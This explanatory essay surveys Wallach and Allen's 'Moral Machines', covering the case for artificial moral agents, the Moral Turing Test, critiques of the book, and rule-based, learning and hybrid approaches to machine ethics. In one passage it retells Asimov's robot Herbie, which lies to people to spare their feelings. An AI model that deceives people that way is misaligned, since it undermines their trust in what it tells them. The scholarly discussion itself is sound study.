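# Wallach and Allen's Moral Machines: Top-Down, Bottom-Up and Hybrid Approaches to Machine Morality

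## Why did Wallach and Allen want machines to have morality, and what kind did they mean?

*Moral Machines: Teaching Robots Right from Wrong* is a book by Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale University, and Colin Allen, a philosopher then at Indiana University. It discusses whether computers and robots should make moral decisions, and how engineers could build them to do so. Oxford University Press released it in November 2008, but the publisher's record for the closing chapter, Wallach and Allen's *Epilogue—(Ro)bot Minds and Human Ethics* (2009), dates the print edition to February 2009. People cite the book under either year. It belongs to machine ethics, the study of how machines themselves might behave ethically, which is narrower than the ethics of how people design and use them. In the published version of a December 2008 talk, Wallach (2010) called it the first book to map machine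 ethics.

Wallach and Allen both came to ethics from other backgrounds. According to Carnegie Council's *Creative Reflections on the History & Role of AI Ethics* (2021), Wallach came out of the civil rights and anti-war movements of the 1960s, worked for a time as a spiritual mentor, and led two computer companies before turning to academic work. Allen studied animal cognition and the philosophy of mind, and had taken postgraduate courses in artificial intelligence. In the 2010 interview *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, Allen recalled that a leading AI researcher had listed making a machine behave ethically among the problems philosophers could help with, and that an AI journal had just invited him to write an article. He took the idea to an ethicist colleague, Gary Varner.

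Allen, Varner and Jason Zinser published the result in 2000 as "Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent". They asked whether anyone could actually compute what Kant's or Bentham's theory recommends, and they introduced the term artificial moral agent (AMA) for a machine that takes moral considerations into account when choosing what to do. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) credits the term to the book, but *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* (Wallach, 2007) credits the 2000 paper. Between 2005 and 2008 Wallach and Allen, often with the consultant Iva Smit, developed much of the book's vocabulary in journal articles, including the division of design strategies into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid.

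Wallach and Allen wrote the book for general readers as well as engineers and ethicists, and their aim was practical. Allen said in the interview that they wanted to know how to morally improve the kinds of machine that engineers were already building, and that they tried not to prejudge what morality is or who has it. They coined the word "(ro)bots" for these machines, which include software as well as hardware.

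### The case for artificial moral agents

On page 9, Wallach and Allen ask three questions, which Peter Danielson quotes in his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews: whether the world needs artificial moral agents (AMAs), whether people want computers making moral decisions, and how engineers and philosophers should design AMAs. Most of the book addresses the third question. The argument that the world needs AMAs is shorter, and Wallach and Allen had already laid out its steps in their papers.

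Wallach and Allen's argument starts from the observation that machines already act without anyone watching. In the interview, Allen gives the examples of software that approves card payments, systems that allocate resources in hospitals, and automatic sentries on national borders. He was not troubled by whether such machines "really" decide anything. They select among options that have moral consequences, and no person checks the selection first.

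Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) point out in *Why Machine Ethics?* that hundreds of engineers may work on a single machine, with separate companies and teams building its components, so perhaps nobody fully understands how the whole machine will respond to new inputs. Designers who can foresee every situation can program an acceptable response to each one, but otherwise the machine itself needs to detect that an option may hurt someone and take that into account when choosing. They think ordinary product safety is not enough to meet this need. A system that unknowingly causes harm may be no more to blame than a toaster that catches fire, but that does not protect the people it harms.

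The book's example of lost oversight (p. 18) is the United States power blackout of 2003, in which software agents and control systems at power plants started shutdown procedures and left people almost no time to intervene. The 2006 paper gives a more everyday example. Allen had driven from Texas to California without using a particular credit card until he was near the Pacific coast. One petrol pump rejected the card, and a pump at a second station directed him to take it to the cashier. He called the card company instead. Its computer had flagged his account because of a purchase almost 2,000 miles from his home with no trail of payments leading there. A human agent heard his explanation and removed the flag.

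These examples support different parts of the argument. The blackout shows that machines can act too fast for people to supervise them, but giving the control software moral capacities would not obviously have helped more than better engineering. The credit card example is closer to the authors' concern. There was fair reason for suspicion, but the program could not take into account that a refusal might strand a driver far from home. Allen and colleagues concede that a tank of fuel matters little morally, and ask how people would feel if an automated medical system refused a relative a life-saving operation. Still, in the case that actually happened, talking to a person by phone was enough to resolve the problem.

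Wallach and Allen knew that the need for AMAs was conditional. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach wrote that people must either build moral decision-making into autonomous (ro)bots or stop extending their use to more activities. Allen and colleagues had gone further in 2006 by arguing that if AMAs turn out to have clear limits, people should give up "a false reliance on autonomous systems" and have humans intervene more in machines' decisions. The argument for AMAs has force for anyone who expects machines to do a growing range of work unsupervised, as Wallach and Allen did.

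In a 2007 paper, Wallach suggests that computers may come to make moral decisions without people ever choosing to let them. Early systems only advise. Hospitals, for example, already used software that gave doctors and administrators risk estimates for very ill patients. But overruling such a system leaves an electronic record that a lawyer could find, so doctors may become reluctant to do it. The system then makes the decisions in practice.

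### Two axes and three levels

Wallach and Allen place machines along two axes, autonomy and ethical sensitivity. Autonomy is a machine's independence from direct human oversight. Ethical sensitivity is its ability to detect and use the morally relevant features of a situation. A hammer has neither. A program that coaches clinicians on informed consent has some sensitivity but almost no autonomy, because the clinician decides. The system that blocked Allen's card had a good deal of autonomy and hardly any sensitivity, the combination that worries Wallach and Allen most.

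Wallach and Allen use the term operational morality for the low end of the axes, where designers have decided in advance what counts as acceptable behaviour in the situations they could foresee. Allen said that this generally suits machines in fairly closed environments with few options for action. Functional morality is further up, where the machine has some capacity of its own to assess moral considerations and respond to them. This requires progress on both axes, since a machine in an open environment has to notice what matters before it can choose well. Full moral agency, at the far end, is the standing of a being that can bear responsibility for what it does. Philosophers usually take this to require consciousness, understanding and free will.

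The card-blocking program can illustrate all three levels (the example is not Wallach and Allen's). Suppose the bank's designers list the cases in which a refusal could hurt a customer. They write a rule that the program never blocks a payment at a hospital, and another that every block triggers a telephone call. The program now has operational morality, because it behaves acceptably in those cases but the designers did all the moral thinking.

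Now suppose the bank wants the program to run in forty countries, with new kinds of purchase appearing every month and no clerk checking the results. The designers can no longer list every case in advance, so they give the program a way to estimate how a refusal would affect the person holding the card. When someone tries to buy fuel at two in the morning, 300 miles from their last payment, the program weighs the risk of stranding them against the likely loss from fraud. It lets the payment through and marks the account for a check the next day. Wallach and Allen call this kind of capacity functional morality. Full moral agency would require a program that understood what it means to be stranded, could freely have done otherwise, and could rightly be blamed by a stranded customer. Nobody knows how to build such a program, and Wallach and Allen's argument does not depend on having one.

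Allen said that he and Wallach did not intend "hard and fast distinctions" between operational and functional morality, and it is easy to find machines that could be classed as either. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, describe a driverless car that, when a crash is unavoidable, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the lane with fewer. They regard it as a very simple AMA that engineers could probably build now. The car could be classed as functionally moral because it responds to situations nobody foresaw, or as operationally moral because its designers settled the moral question when they chose the principle it follows.

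The philosopher James Moor made similar distinctions, and Beavers, in *Moral Machines*, his review of the book, notes that Wallach and Allen borrow from Moor. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor begins with ethical impact agents, any machines whose actions have ethical consequences, including a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have safety or security built into their design, like a cash machine that must dispense the right amount. Explicit ethical agents can process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. Full ethical agents also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do.

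Moor's implicit agents correspond roughly to operational morality and his explicit agents to functional morality. The match is loose because Moor classifies machines by the role ethics plays in how they work, and his explicit agents have general principles that they adjust to the case. Wallach and Allen instead measure how sensitive a machine is to morally relevant facts and how independently it acts, whether or not it has principles. They agree with Moor on the practical target, since he thought full agents were too ambitious a goal for now and implicit agents not ambitious enough.

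### Why consciousness could wait

Many philosophers would object that a thing without consciousness or free will cannot be moral, whatever it does. Wallach and Allen do not try to refute this, but write that functional equivalence of behaviour is "all that can possibly matter for the practical issues of designing AMAs" (p. 68, quoted by Beavers). They add that human understanding and consciousness evolved as solutions to particular challenges, and that other solutions may exist (p. 69). In 2006 Allen, Wallach and Smit said they disagreed with one another about whether a suitably programmed computer could have a mind, but agreed that one could work on getting machines to behave acceptably either way.

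In his 2008 talk, Wallach compares AMAs to chess programs, as the book's last chapter does. He says that chess programs win tournaments without ever getting credit for it, and that an AMA might likewise succeed even though nobody could ever hold it responsible. Moor uses chess in the same way, arguing that what matters is that the program receives adequate information about the game and processes it well enough to make good moves. He also suggests that people may need free will because they have temptations to overcome, and that engineers could perhaps leave the temptations out of machines. Allen made a related point in the interview, saying that some theorists see the conflict between selfish inclination and duty as the central problem of moral agency, and that this view presupposes a psychology machines may not share.

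This reasoning holds as long as a machine can produce the behaviour without the inner life. Moral life, unlike chess, has no settled rules or agreed way of winning, and a machine might need something like feeling or understanding to respond well to people. Consciousness would then become an engineering requirement, a possibility Wallach and Allen discuss later in the book.

If behaviour is what counts, one way to judge it is the Moral Turing Test, which Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed in 2000 and Wallach and Allen return to in their fourth chapter. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge converses with a hidden human and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. The moral version limits the conversation to morality, and the machine passes if judges identify it no more often than they would by chance. The test is attractive because it doesn't require people to agree on an ethical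 theory first.

The three authors immediately saw difficulties. A conversation would test how well someone talks about morality, and many decent people talk about it badly. The judge could instead read descriptions of what the human and the machine each did, but might then identify the machine because it behaved better than people do. They therefore considered a version in which the judge says which of two actions is less moral, and the machine passes if its actions are not picked more often than the human's. Even this standard is modest, because human conduct is not very good and a machine could pass on average while doing some dreadful things.

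Passing the moral Turing test would show that a machine's moral performance in the tested cases is hard to distinguish from a person's or no worse. It would not show that the machine understands anything or bears responsibility, and it would give limited assurance about situations unlike those tested. Philosophers still dispute how much to conclude from a pass. Bohn (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, defends it as a sufficiency test, in which passing is enough to count as acting morally but failing need not show the opposite. Diane Proudfoot criticised the idea the same year, and Bohn replied in 2025. Moor preferred asking a robot to justify its decisions, because he thought people disagree too much about the right answers for simple comparison to work. His approach again makes the result depend on articulate speech, which had bothered Allen, Varner and Zinser.

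### Danielson's alternatives to autonomy

Danielson liked the book's framework but thought its stress on autonomy tendentious. The book makes independence from direct oversight part of the definition of an artificial moral agent (p. 3), which obscures the option of making a machine safe by giving it less independence. Wallach and Allen do mention that engineers often expect a (ro)bot in difficulty to stop and wait for a human (p. 15), but then ask whether such a machine would be autonomous enough. Danielson asks whether that means autonomous enough to do its job well or to meet the definition.

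Danielson describes two alternatives. One is to segregate robots from people, as factories and mines usually do. A lift is in effect a robot train, but the philosophers' trolley dilemma (whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person and spares five) never arises because the shaft keeps people off the track. The other is human intervention that goes beyond stopping and waiting. A surgeon controls a surgical robot in real time, and Danielson argues that this close control makes robots usable in a field as ethically constrained as medicine. He also complains that the word "(ro)bots" makes some systems sound as urgent as the power grid when they aren't. Software that trawls the web for personal data does not need to act in a split second, and the companies that run it cannot use cost as an excuse for avoiding human oversight.

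All this weakens the book's emphasis more than its argument, given the fallback that Allen, Wallach and Smit had already allowed. Lifts and operating theatres are also places that people have arranged in advance. Danielson himself cites the philosopher Robert Sparrow on military plans for small groups of soldiers to deploy large numbers of robots, which would make oversight impossible. Sparrow's answer was to ban the weapons. An AMA is worth building where people can't fence the machine off or supervise it, and aren't willing to do without it. The book does little to establish how many such places exist.

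### Does the word "agent" let people off?

Another objection is that calling machines "agents" helps people abdicate responsibility for their own technology. The computer ethicists Deborah Johnson and Frances Grodzinsky are most closely associated with this view. Johnson, writing with Keith Miller in 2008, insisted that responsibility should stay "tethered to humans". Grodzinsky, with Miller and Marty Wolf, has held that a robot is an artefact and that its developers or owners are responsible for whatever it does.

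In pages 197 to 199 of the book, which Allen (2011) reproduced in the online discussion *The Future of Moral Machines*, Wallach and Allen acknowledge that calling a machine a moral agent might tempt people to shift their own responsibility onto it. They answer by analogy that someone who hires a contract killer cannot plead that the killer should have applied his own ethical standards. In general, they argue, the agency of those who work for you does not cancel your responsibility for what they do.

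The analogy with a contract killer proves less than Wallach and Allen need, because the killer's client intends the death. The difficult cases with machines are harms that nobody intended or foresaw, and the whole argument for AMAs assumes that such cases will be common. On the same pages, Wallach and Allen cite Helen Nissenbaum's point that blame is hard to assign when "many hands" build a complex system, and they recall how long investigators took to trace the 1986 Challenger disaster to small O-rings. They also predict something close to what the critics fear, that companies may promote an independent legal status for intelligent machines, like that of corporations, to limit their own obligations.

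In his 2010 interview Allen gave another reply. He took the concern seriously, but thought the phrase "artificial moral agents" creates a kind of dissonance that might help make users wary of overestimating the machines. He said the word "artificial" also draws attention to the part people play in shaping them. This is a guess about psychology, and there is some evidence against it. Formosa and Ryan cite research from 2016 suggesting that people tend to treat robots as morally responsible even when the robots plainly are not. They think the law can solve this problem, for instance by making manufacturers or owners take full legal responsibility for driverless cars.

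Wallach and Allen say that questions of accountability after the event do not solve the engineering problem (p. 204). Danielson doubts that the two can be separated, because arrangements for responsibility can determine what engineers build. His example is black-box recorders, which are increasingly common in trucks, because fleet owners want to know what the driver did, but rare in private cars, because their owners have little interest in collecting evidence against themselves.

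### Would safe machines be enough?

The most sustained criticism of the case for AMAs came a decade after the book. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) examined the reasons machine ethicists had given, several of them in Wallach and Allen's words, and rejected them all. They mainly distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog works among frail people and could hurt them, but nobody asks it to reason ethically. Corti, an AI system, analyzes emergency calls and estimates from speech and breathing whether the caller is at risk of a heart attack. Lives can depend on its estimate, but a human operator decides what to do.

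They also reject harm and unpredictability as reasons to give machines morality. Lawnmowers have guards and lift doors have sensors, and if the goal is to prevent injury, it is misleading to call a machine "moral" when we mean "safe". An unpredictable machine doesn't need morality either if people restrict where it works. The designers of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, may not know its next move, but this harms no one. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins concluded that policy makers should place a moratorium on selling robots with supposed ethical reasoning skills until someone offers better reasons.

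Poulsen and colleagues, eight authors who answered separately, did not defend a common position. Susan and Michael Anderson said that the critics had misread the claim of inevitability. The Andersons had foreseen autonomous machines whose actions matter ethically, and they were content to keep humans in the loop where the ethics is in dispute. Fabio Fossa argued that if a job demands moral agency of the person who does it, then anyone who hands the whole job to an autonomous machine hands over the moral role too. Corti is not a counterexample, since the operator has kept the part of the job that calls for judgment. But operators may stop exercising that judgment, if Wallach was right about doctors and their advisory software.

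Formosa and Ryan give the more systematic reply. They agree that a toaster only has to be safe, but argue that safety gives no guidance when a machine must weigh one person's safety against another's, as a robotic triage nurse would. A machine that only has to be safe also need not pull someone out of a river. And safety can conflict with other values, as when a patient refuses medicine and the safest course is to insist. They hold that a machine needs moral capacities when it faces choices like these and a human decision would be impossible, too slow or otherwise unsuitable.

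Wallach and Allen argued that because designers cannot predict what a system will do, the system must weigh harms itself. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins were right that this does not follow wherever people can restrict the setting or keep the decision for themselves. Formosa and Ryan repair the argument by limiting it to certain conditions, so whether a machine must weigh harms itself depends on the machine. Adam Poulsen, for example, would give a care robot limited freedom to adapt its behaviour to a patient's values. He would not give a surgical robot this freedom, because an ethical decision that interrupted an operation might injure the patient.

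## Can morality be programmed as rules, learned from experience, or both?

For machines that do need to weigh harms themselves, *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) discusses design strategies including programming an ethical theory (top-down), letting acceptable behaviour emerge from learning or simulated evolution (bottom-up), and combining the two (hybrid). *Moral Machines* keeps this division, which *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) calls the most influential scheme of its kind.

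### Ethical theories as programs

Wallach and Allen, in a 2008 paper with Smit, define a top-down approach as one that takes an ethical theory and analyses "its computational requirements to guide the design of algorithms and subsystems" that implement it. The book gives much the same definition on pages 79 and 80. Luthra (2018), in *How do we Develop Ethically Aware AI?*, explains that the term combines two older meanings. In engineering, it means splitting a task into simpler subtasks, and in ethics, it means applying general principles to particular cases.

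Allen said in his interview that rules make a machine's ethical commitments explicit, and that people can use them to explain what it did. Engineers can also check a rule-based machine more easily because, according to *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024), they can draw on a long history of verifying programs that reason with symbols. Even a perfect proof would show only that the machine keeps to its principles, so someone still has to choose good ones.

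Many people first suggest the laws of robotics that Isaac Asimov wrote for his stories in the 1940s. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey humans unless that would break the first law, and protect itself unless that would break either of the others. A single law can conflict with itself, even though ranking the laws seems to settle any conflict between them. Luthra retells the story of Herbie, a mind-reading robot that lies to people because the truth would hurt them. Two mathematicians badly need the answer to a problem, but getting it from a machine would wound their pride. Herbie harms them whether it speaks or keeps quiet, and it breaks down.

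Herbie's trouble arises partly because Asimov never defined "harm" precisely enough to settle whether a kind lie counts. Wallach adds that a robot would need a large store of knowledge to apply the laws, including their exceptions and what motivates people. In 1985 Asimov added a law that put humanity as a whole first, but the dilemmas remained. Roger Clarke, an information technologist who studied the stories, thought an engineer might well conclude from them that rules are a poor way to make robots behave morally.

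Utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness overall, counting everyone affected equally. It looks easier to compute, and in 2004 Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen wrote a program called Jeremy to do it. For each possible action, the user lists the people affected and enters how pleased or displeased each would be (for example, from −2 to 2), for how long, and how probably. Jeremy then calculates

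total net pleasure = the sum, over everyone affected, of intensity × duration × probability

and recommends the action with the highest total. Take the card-blocking program again, with invented numbers. If blocking a payment has an 80% chance of making an honest customer very unhappy (−2) for one day, it scores −1.6. If allowing it has a 20% chance of making the customer mildly unhappy (−1) for three days while the bank sorts out a fraud, it scores −0.6. Jeremy would allow the payment.

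A machine acting alone would have to supply the actions, the people and the numbers itself, and utilitarianism sets no limit on how far ahead it should look. Allen calls this a "computational black hole", because nobody could gather and process all the information the rule requires. Suppose, for illustration, that a blocked payment can lead to ten morally different situations, and each of those can lead to ten more. Three steps ahead there are 1,000 chains of events to assess, six steps ahead a million, and twelve steps ahead a trillion. A computer that assesses a million chains a second needs one second for six steps and more than eleven days for twelve. A computer a thousand times faster gets only three steps further in the same time.

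Designers could limit how far a program searches for consequences. Wallach, Allen and Smit accepted in 2008 that time and capacity limit human moral reasoning, and that a program could have similar limits. But someone has to decide where the search stops, and it may stop one step before an important consequence, such as a stranded driver missing a hospital appointment.

Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, in its best-known form, tells people to act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow. A program would need to state the principle behind its own action, model a world in which everyone acted on it, and detect whether anything goes wrong. The first step is difficult because one action fits many principles. A program that screens card payments may be acting on "Block payments that look like fraud", which seems fine as a universal rule, and also on "Leave travellers without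 fuel when their spending looks odd", which does not. Choosing the principle that fairly describes the action takes the moral judgment that the program was supposed to provide.

The theories also conflict. In one version of the trolley dilemma, the only way to save five people is to push a heavy man off a bridge into the trolley's path. A utilitarian calculation favours pushing him, while Kant's rule against using a person merely as a means forbids it.

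Wallach and Allen conclude that top-down theorizing is "computationally unworkable for real-time decisions" (p. 215). In 2006 Allen and colleagues had asked how a theory can guide people if nobody can compute it. Many utilitarians would answer that their principle is a standard for judging actions, and that people usually do better to choose what to do by habit or rule of thumb. A theory that doesn't help in the moment may still be useful for judging decisions afterwards, and the hybrid proposal relies on this.

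Engineers might prefer to skip moral theories and treat ethics as extra constraints on a program. Allen and colleagues note that these constraints can be specific, like speed limits, or abstract, like never harming a human. They can also be hard, so that the machine never breaks them, or soft, so that it may stretch them to meet other goals. Such a machine would behave inoffensively as long as every situation fitted the constraints its designers had predicted, so it would have only operational morality.

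### Letting good behaviour emerge

In the bottom-up approach, designers set up an environment in which the machine tries out courses of action and "is rewarded for behavior that is morally praiseworthy" (quoted from the book in Skills4Good AI's *Teaching Morality to AI Machines*). Designers may use a moral theory to define success, but they don't give the machine a theory to run.

One model is evolution. Some game theorists and evolutionary psychologists think natural selection favoured moral tendencies such as cooperation and fairness. A programmer can imitate this by letting a population of simple agents interact and copying the successful ones, with small random changes, over many generations. Danielson had studied how social values emerge in simulations of this kind. Another model is a child's upbringing. Alan Turing had suggested in 1950 that programmers should try to simulate a child's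 mind and then educate it. Wallach mentions the psychologists Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, whose theories of how children's moral reasoning develops might provide stages for such an education. If it worked for one machine, engineers could copy the software to others without repeating the training.

Allen thinks the main strength of learning systems is that they can adapt to new situations and generalize from limited information. A card program that had learned from years of payments and complaints might respond sensibly to a kind of purchase that nobody had thought to list.

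But evolution and learning are slow, even on computers that run through many generations in seconds. Wallach (2007) said in a talk that it is difficult to evolve any complex agent inside a computer. An agent that evolved its moral capacities in a virtual world will also not necessarily make good decisions in the physical one (p. 104). Allen and colleagues point out that training children doesn't reliably produce good adults, so they questioned how reliable training would be for machines.

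A bigger difficulty is deciding what to reward, because there is no agreed score for moral conduct. Rewarding whatever people approve of would teach the machine their preferences, which Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) distinguish from ethical principles that people could reasonably defend. Allen says that when a complex learning system does something terrible, it is often unclear why.

### Two early systems

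Wallach described the machine ethics of the time as mostly philosophical reflection, with a few experiments. Some of the experiments tried to handle conflicting rules by having a machine learn which rule should take priority.

The Andersons and Armen followed Jeremy with a program called W.D., after the philosopher W. D. Ross. Ross listed seven prima facie duties, including keeping promises and avoiding harm, each of which binds people unless a stronger duty overrides it. He gave no method for deciding which duty is stronger in a particular case. W.D. starts by giving all seven duties the same weight. The user rates how far each possible action satisfies or violates each duty, and the program recommends the action with the highest weighted total. If the trainer says a different action was right, the program adjusts the weights.

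Anderson et al., in *MedEthEx*, built a medical adviser along similar lines, using Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's principles of biomedical ethics. In its test dilemma, a patient has refused treatment, and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The dilemma involved three duties and 18 possible cases. The program trained on four of these cases and learned a principle that covered the rest. Under this principle, the health worker should challenge the refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause harm or sacrifice a major benefit.

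It is a sensible principle that people can read. But there were only 18 cases because the designers had already reduced every patient's situation to a few numbers, and ethicists supplied the right answers. The three labels are also applied loosely. *Have a break from making decisions, have a MARS* (2021) lists both W.D. and MedEthEx as bottom-up, while Luthra calls W.D. a hybrid because it learns how to weigh duties that its designers chose.

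The philosopher Marcello Guarini trained a neural network to sort actions into acceptable and unacceptable without using a list of duties. A neural network is a program that learns by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. Guarini trained his on 22 cases and tested it on 62. Each case named someone who acted, someone affected, and whether the first killed the second or let them die, usually with a motive or a consequence. A typical case would be "Jill kills Jack out of revenge." Guarini judged the network's answers against the views of 60 students in his ethics class.

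According to Luthra, the network responded plausibly to many new cases, including suicides, which were absent from the training set. It had trouble when a bad motive came with a good consequence. When Jill killed Jack out of revenge and his death saved many innocent people, the network classified the killing as acceptable, but the students did not. After Guarini added six training cases that combined motives with consequences, the network gave the same answer as the students.

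Guarini's network did not use explicit moral rules, but its answers fitted rules such as "killing always contributes to an action's wrongness". He compares this to the Earth, which moves according to the law of gravity but does not consult it the way a judge consults a statute. The experiment is tiny. As with MedEthEx, a person had already picked out the morally relevant features, so neither system had much ethical sensitivity of its own.

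### Reacting first and judging afterwards

Wallach and Allen's own proposal borrows from Aristotle, who thought that people become good largely through practice. In the book's eighth chapter, *Merging Top-Down and Bottom-Up* (2009), they treat virtues as a natural hybrid of the two approaches. People can describe honesty or kindness explicitly, but they seem to acquire such traits from the bottom up. Wallach and Allen consider neural networks as a way to train (ro)bots to acquire traits similarly.

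Allen explained in the interview how this might work. Training would first give the machine quick, fundamentally sound reactions. He thought rules alone could not provide these, because a rule like "never borrow a tool without asking" has exceptions that a good agent would recognize. The machine would then monitor what happens and evaluate the results against explicit principles. If it found that it had hurt someone or violated their rights, it should retrain its reactions or revise its principles.

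Suppose the card program blocks a payment because it resembles past frauds, then learns the next day that the customer had to spend the night in a car park. It rates the block as more harmful than the likely fraud and becomes less likely to block fuel purchases far from home. (This example is not Wallach and Allen's.) The program no longer has to search a trillion possible futures before acting, because it can adjust after seeing the actual outcome.

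The system still has to estimate what would have happened if it had allowed the payment. It also has to distinguish a bad decision from bad luck, because a reasonable decision to block a payment will sometimes strand an honest driver. The proposal suits petrol pumps better than operating theatres, where a first mistake can be too serious to use as a lesson.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin's design, for robots that use lethal force, was much more definite. His "ethical governor" checks an action immediately before the robot carries it out and can block it. A separate "ethical adaptor" updates the robot's constraints if a later evaluation finds that the robot broke a rule. Allen saw considerable similarity to his own hybrid, and thought the adaptor was the closer match because it works after the robot has acted. But Arkin treats the rules themselves, such as the Geneva Conventions, as known and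 fixed, whereas Allen and Wallach wanted the machine to be able to revise its principles too.

Arkin can fix the rules because he considers only well-defined battlefields and identifiable enemies. He argued that robots there could behave better than soldiers, who sometimes commit war crimes because they are angry or afraid. Limiting the setting in this way makes the engineering easier, but it assumes that the robot can tell who the enemy is. If it mistakes a farmer for a fighter, even perfect obedience to the Geneva Conventions will not protect him. Wallach and Allen had no objection to Arkin's architecture as a way of getting a job done (p. 172), but they preferred to work from LIDA, a model of human cognition.

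### Does a machine need principles at all?

Danielson thought Wallach and Allen had dismissed top-down design too quickly. His counterexample was a program by the computer scientists Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya, who started from research on how people judge trolley cases. Wallach and Allen cite these cases to show how complicated people's moral responses are (p. 14). Pereira and Saptawijaya instead found judgments that are widely shared across very different populations and fit the principle of double effect. Under this principle, causing harm may be permissible as a side effect of doing good, but not as the means. It therefore allows diverting the trolley but not pushing the man off the bridge. Their logic program encodes the principle, evaluates the results of each option, and can give reasons for its choice that people understand.

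The program shows that conflicting intuitions need not defeat a rule-based machine. It doesn't address the other problems, because a trolley case specifies two options, certain outcomes and an exact number of deaths. Whoever writes the case has already done the searching and perceiving that Wallach and Allen thought would overwhelm a top-down machine. Danielson's point applies better to specialized machines, whose designers can narrow the situations in advance.

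The philosopher Jonathan Dancy objected from the opposite direction. He defends moral particularism, the view that a consideration which counts in favour of an action in one case may count for nothing, or even against it, in another. In his 2011 online exchange with Allen, he argued that requiring a moral machine to follow principles was "a piece of optional theory", and that people want a machine that picks the appropriate response to each situation. His example was negligence, which competent people can recognize case by case although there are no general criteria for it. He suggested that neural networks might learn from past cases much as children do, and that engineers could then copy this competence from one machine to another.

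Allen agreed with much of this. He said the editors of his original essay had cut two sentences proposing that ethical theories mainly highlight dimensions for evaluating actions afterwards, such as overall well-being or respect for others. A machine need not use them as reasons when it acts. He regarded them as rules of thumb, with no higher principle to settle conflicts between them. He also pointed out that the book discusses Dancy's idea about neural networks approvingly (pp. 122–123 and 132). He then took Dancy to be saying that nobody knew how to build machines with subtle judgment and that nobody should try. Dancy replied that he had meant only machines that follow moral principles in the right way, and that there was clearly middle ground between them.

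Guarini's network learned to classify cases without consulting principles, as Dancy had hoped. But Guarini also asked how an agent would know that its earlier classifications needed revising, and he concluded that particularists underestimate the role of principles. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, he treats certain short, statable principles as attempts to spell out the ways cases resemble each other. This gives some support to Allen's division of labour, in which a machine can react without principles but needs them to correct itself. The evidence is limited, however, because the network was trained on only a few dozen sentences about Jack and Jill.

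The hybrid approach is more a direction for research than a design. Tolmeijer and colleagues say the challenge is to combine the two approaches appropriately, and later researchers have done so in quite different ways. *Specifying Agent Ethics* describes hybrids in which a machine learns some of the information a theory needs, such as how good each outcome would be, and the theory then helps make the decision. In these hybrids the theory is applied before the machine acts, whereas Allen wanted principles to play much of their role afterwards. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), members of the public list the features they consider morally relevant.

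Allen admitted that getting a machine to re-evaluate itself was a very hard problem, and perhaps the point where the project "really does slide down the slope into science fiction". When a trained reaction and a principle disagree, either could be wrong. Allen gave no method for deciding which to change, and an engineer would need one to build the machine he described.

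## Does a moral machine need emotions and other faculties beyond reason?

A machine has to notice that someone is hurt before it can correct itself for hurting them. People mostly notice this without reasoning, when they see a face fall or hear a voice change. Wallach and Allen call such abilities supra-rational faculties. In a 2007 talk, Wallach explained that he meant faculties beyond what people normally think of as moral reasoning. In *Consciousness and Ethics* (2011), Wallach, Allen and Franklin list emotions, empathy, sociability, a theory of mind, an embodied relationship with the environment, consciousness and an understanding of what symbols mean, and they say the list might grow.

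The Stoic philosophers of Greece and Rome wanted moral reasoning free of passion, and a computer has no temper or prejudice to overcome. It can also take in more information than a person and compare more courses of action. Wallach granted in a 2007 paper that such a machine might seem the perfect moral reasoner, but he thought people were still better at framing a problem, working with incomplete information and understanding what their choices mean. He also pointed out that people often work out what is acceptable in social situations as they go along, by responding to each other, so a machine could not always reason its way to the answer beforehand.

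Some psychology supports the view that morality depends on emotion. In Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist model, most moral behaviour comes from quick emotional intuitions, and conscious reasoning plays a smaller part. Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that other psychologists have tried to give reasoning back its central role. But all this research describes how people judge, and a machine might reach good judgments differently, so it is more useful to ask what a machine would get wrong without each faculty.

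### Detecting, representing and having emotions

Wallach suggested in his talk that emotions may provide the structure that supports human reasoning. Likes and dislikes determine what seems worth considering before a person starts to deliberate. A machine without emotions would need another way to pick out the few relevant facts from thousands of irrelevant ones. Allen thought that emotions felt after an action, such as pride, regret or shame, also strengthen or weaken a person's tendency to repeat it.

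A machine might do some of this without feeling anything. The easiest ability to justify is detecting people's emotions. A robot that looks after an elderly person at home must be able to detect when its patient is confused. Allen thought that a robot whose actions cause anger or sadness should re-evaluate those actions, though it should not always change them. A child who cries at an injection, for example, may still need it. But people may not welcome this ability. Wallach reported that ethics review boards were already asking Rosalind Picard's laboratory at MIT, which works on computers that respond to emotion, what to tell people whose feelings its systems might detect.

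A machine can also represent emotions internally, as a number that affects what it does next, or show them on its face. Kismet, a robot head that MIT had retired by 2007, and Nexi, a later MIT robot, both had expressive faces. Allen warned that if such a robot responds to a sad face with a sad face, the person may think it has more empathy than it does. He thought this was dangerous if the robot could not help with whatever was making the person sad. For example, an elderly patient might tell a robot about chest pain, mistake its worried look for understanding, and never call a doctor.

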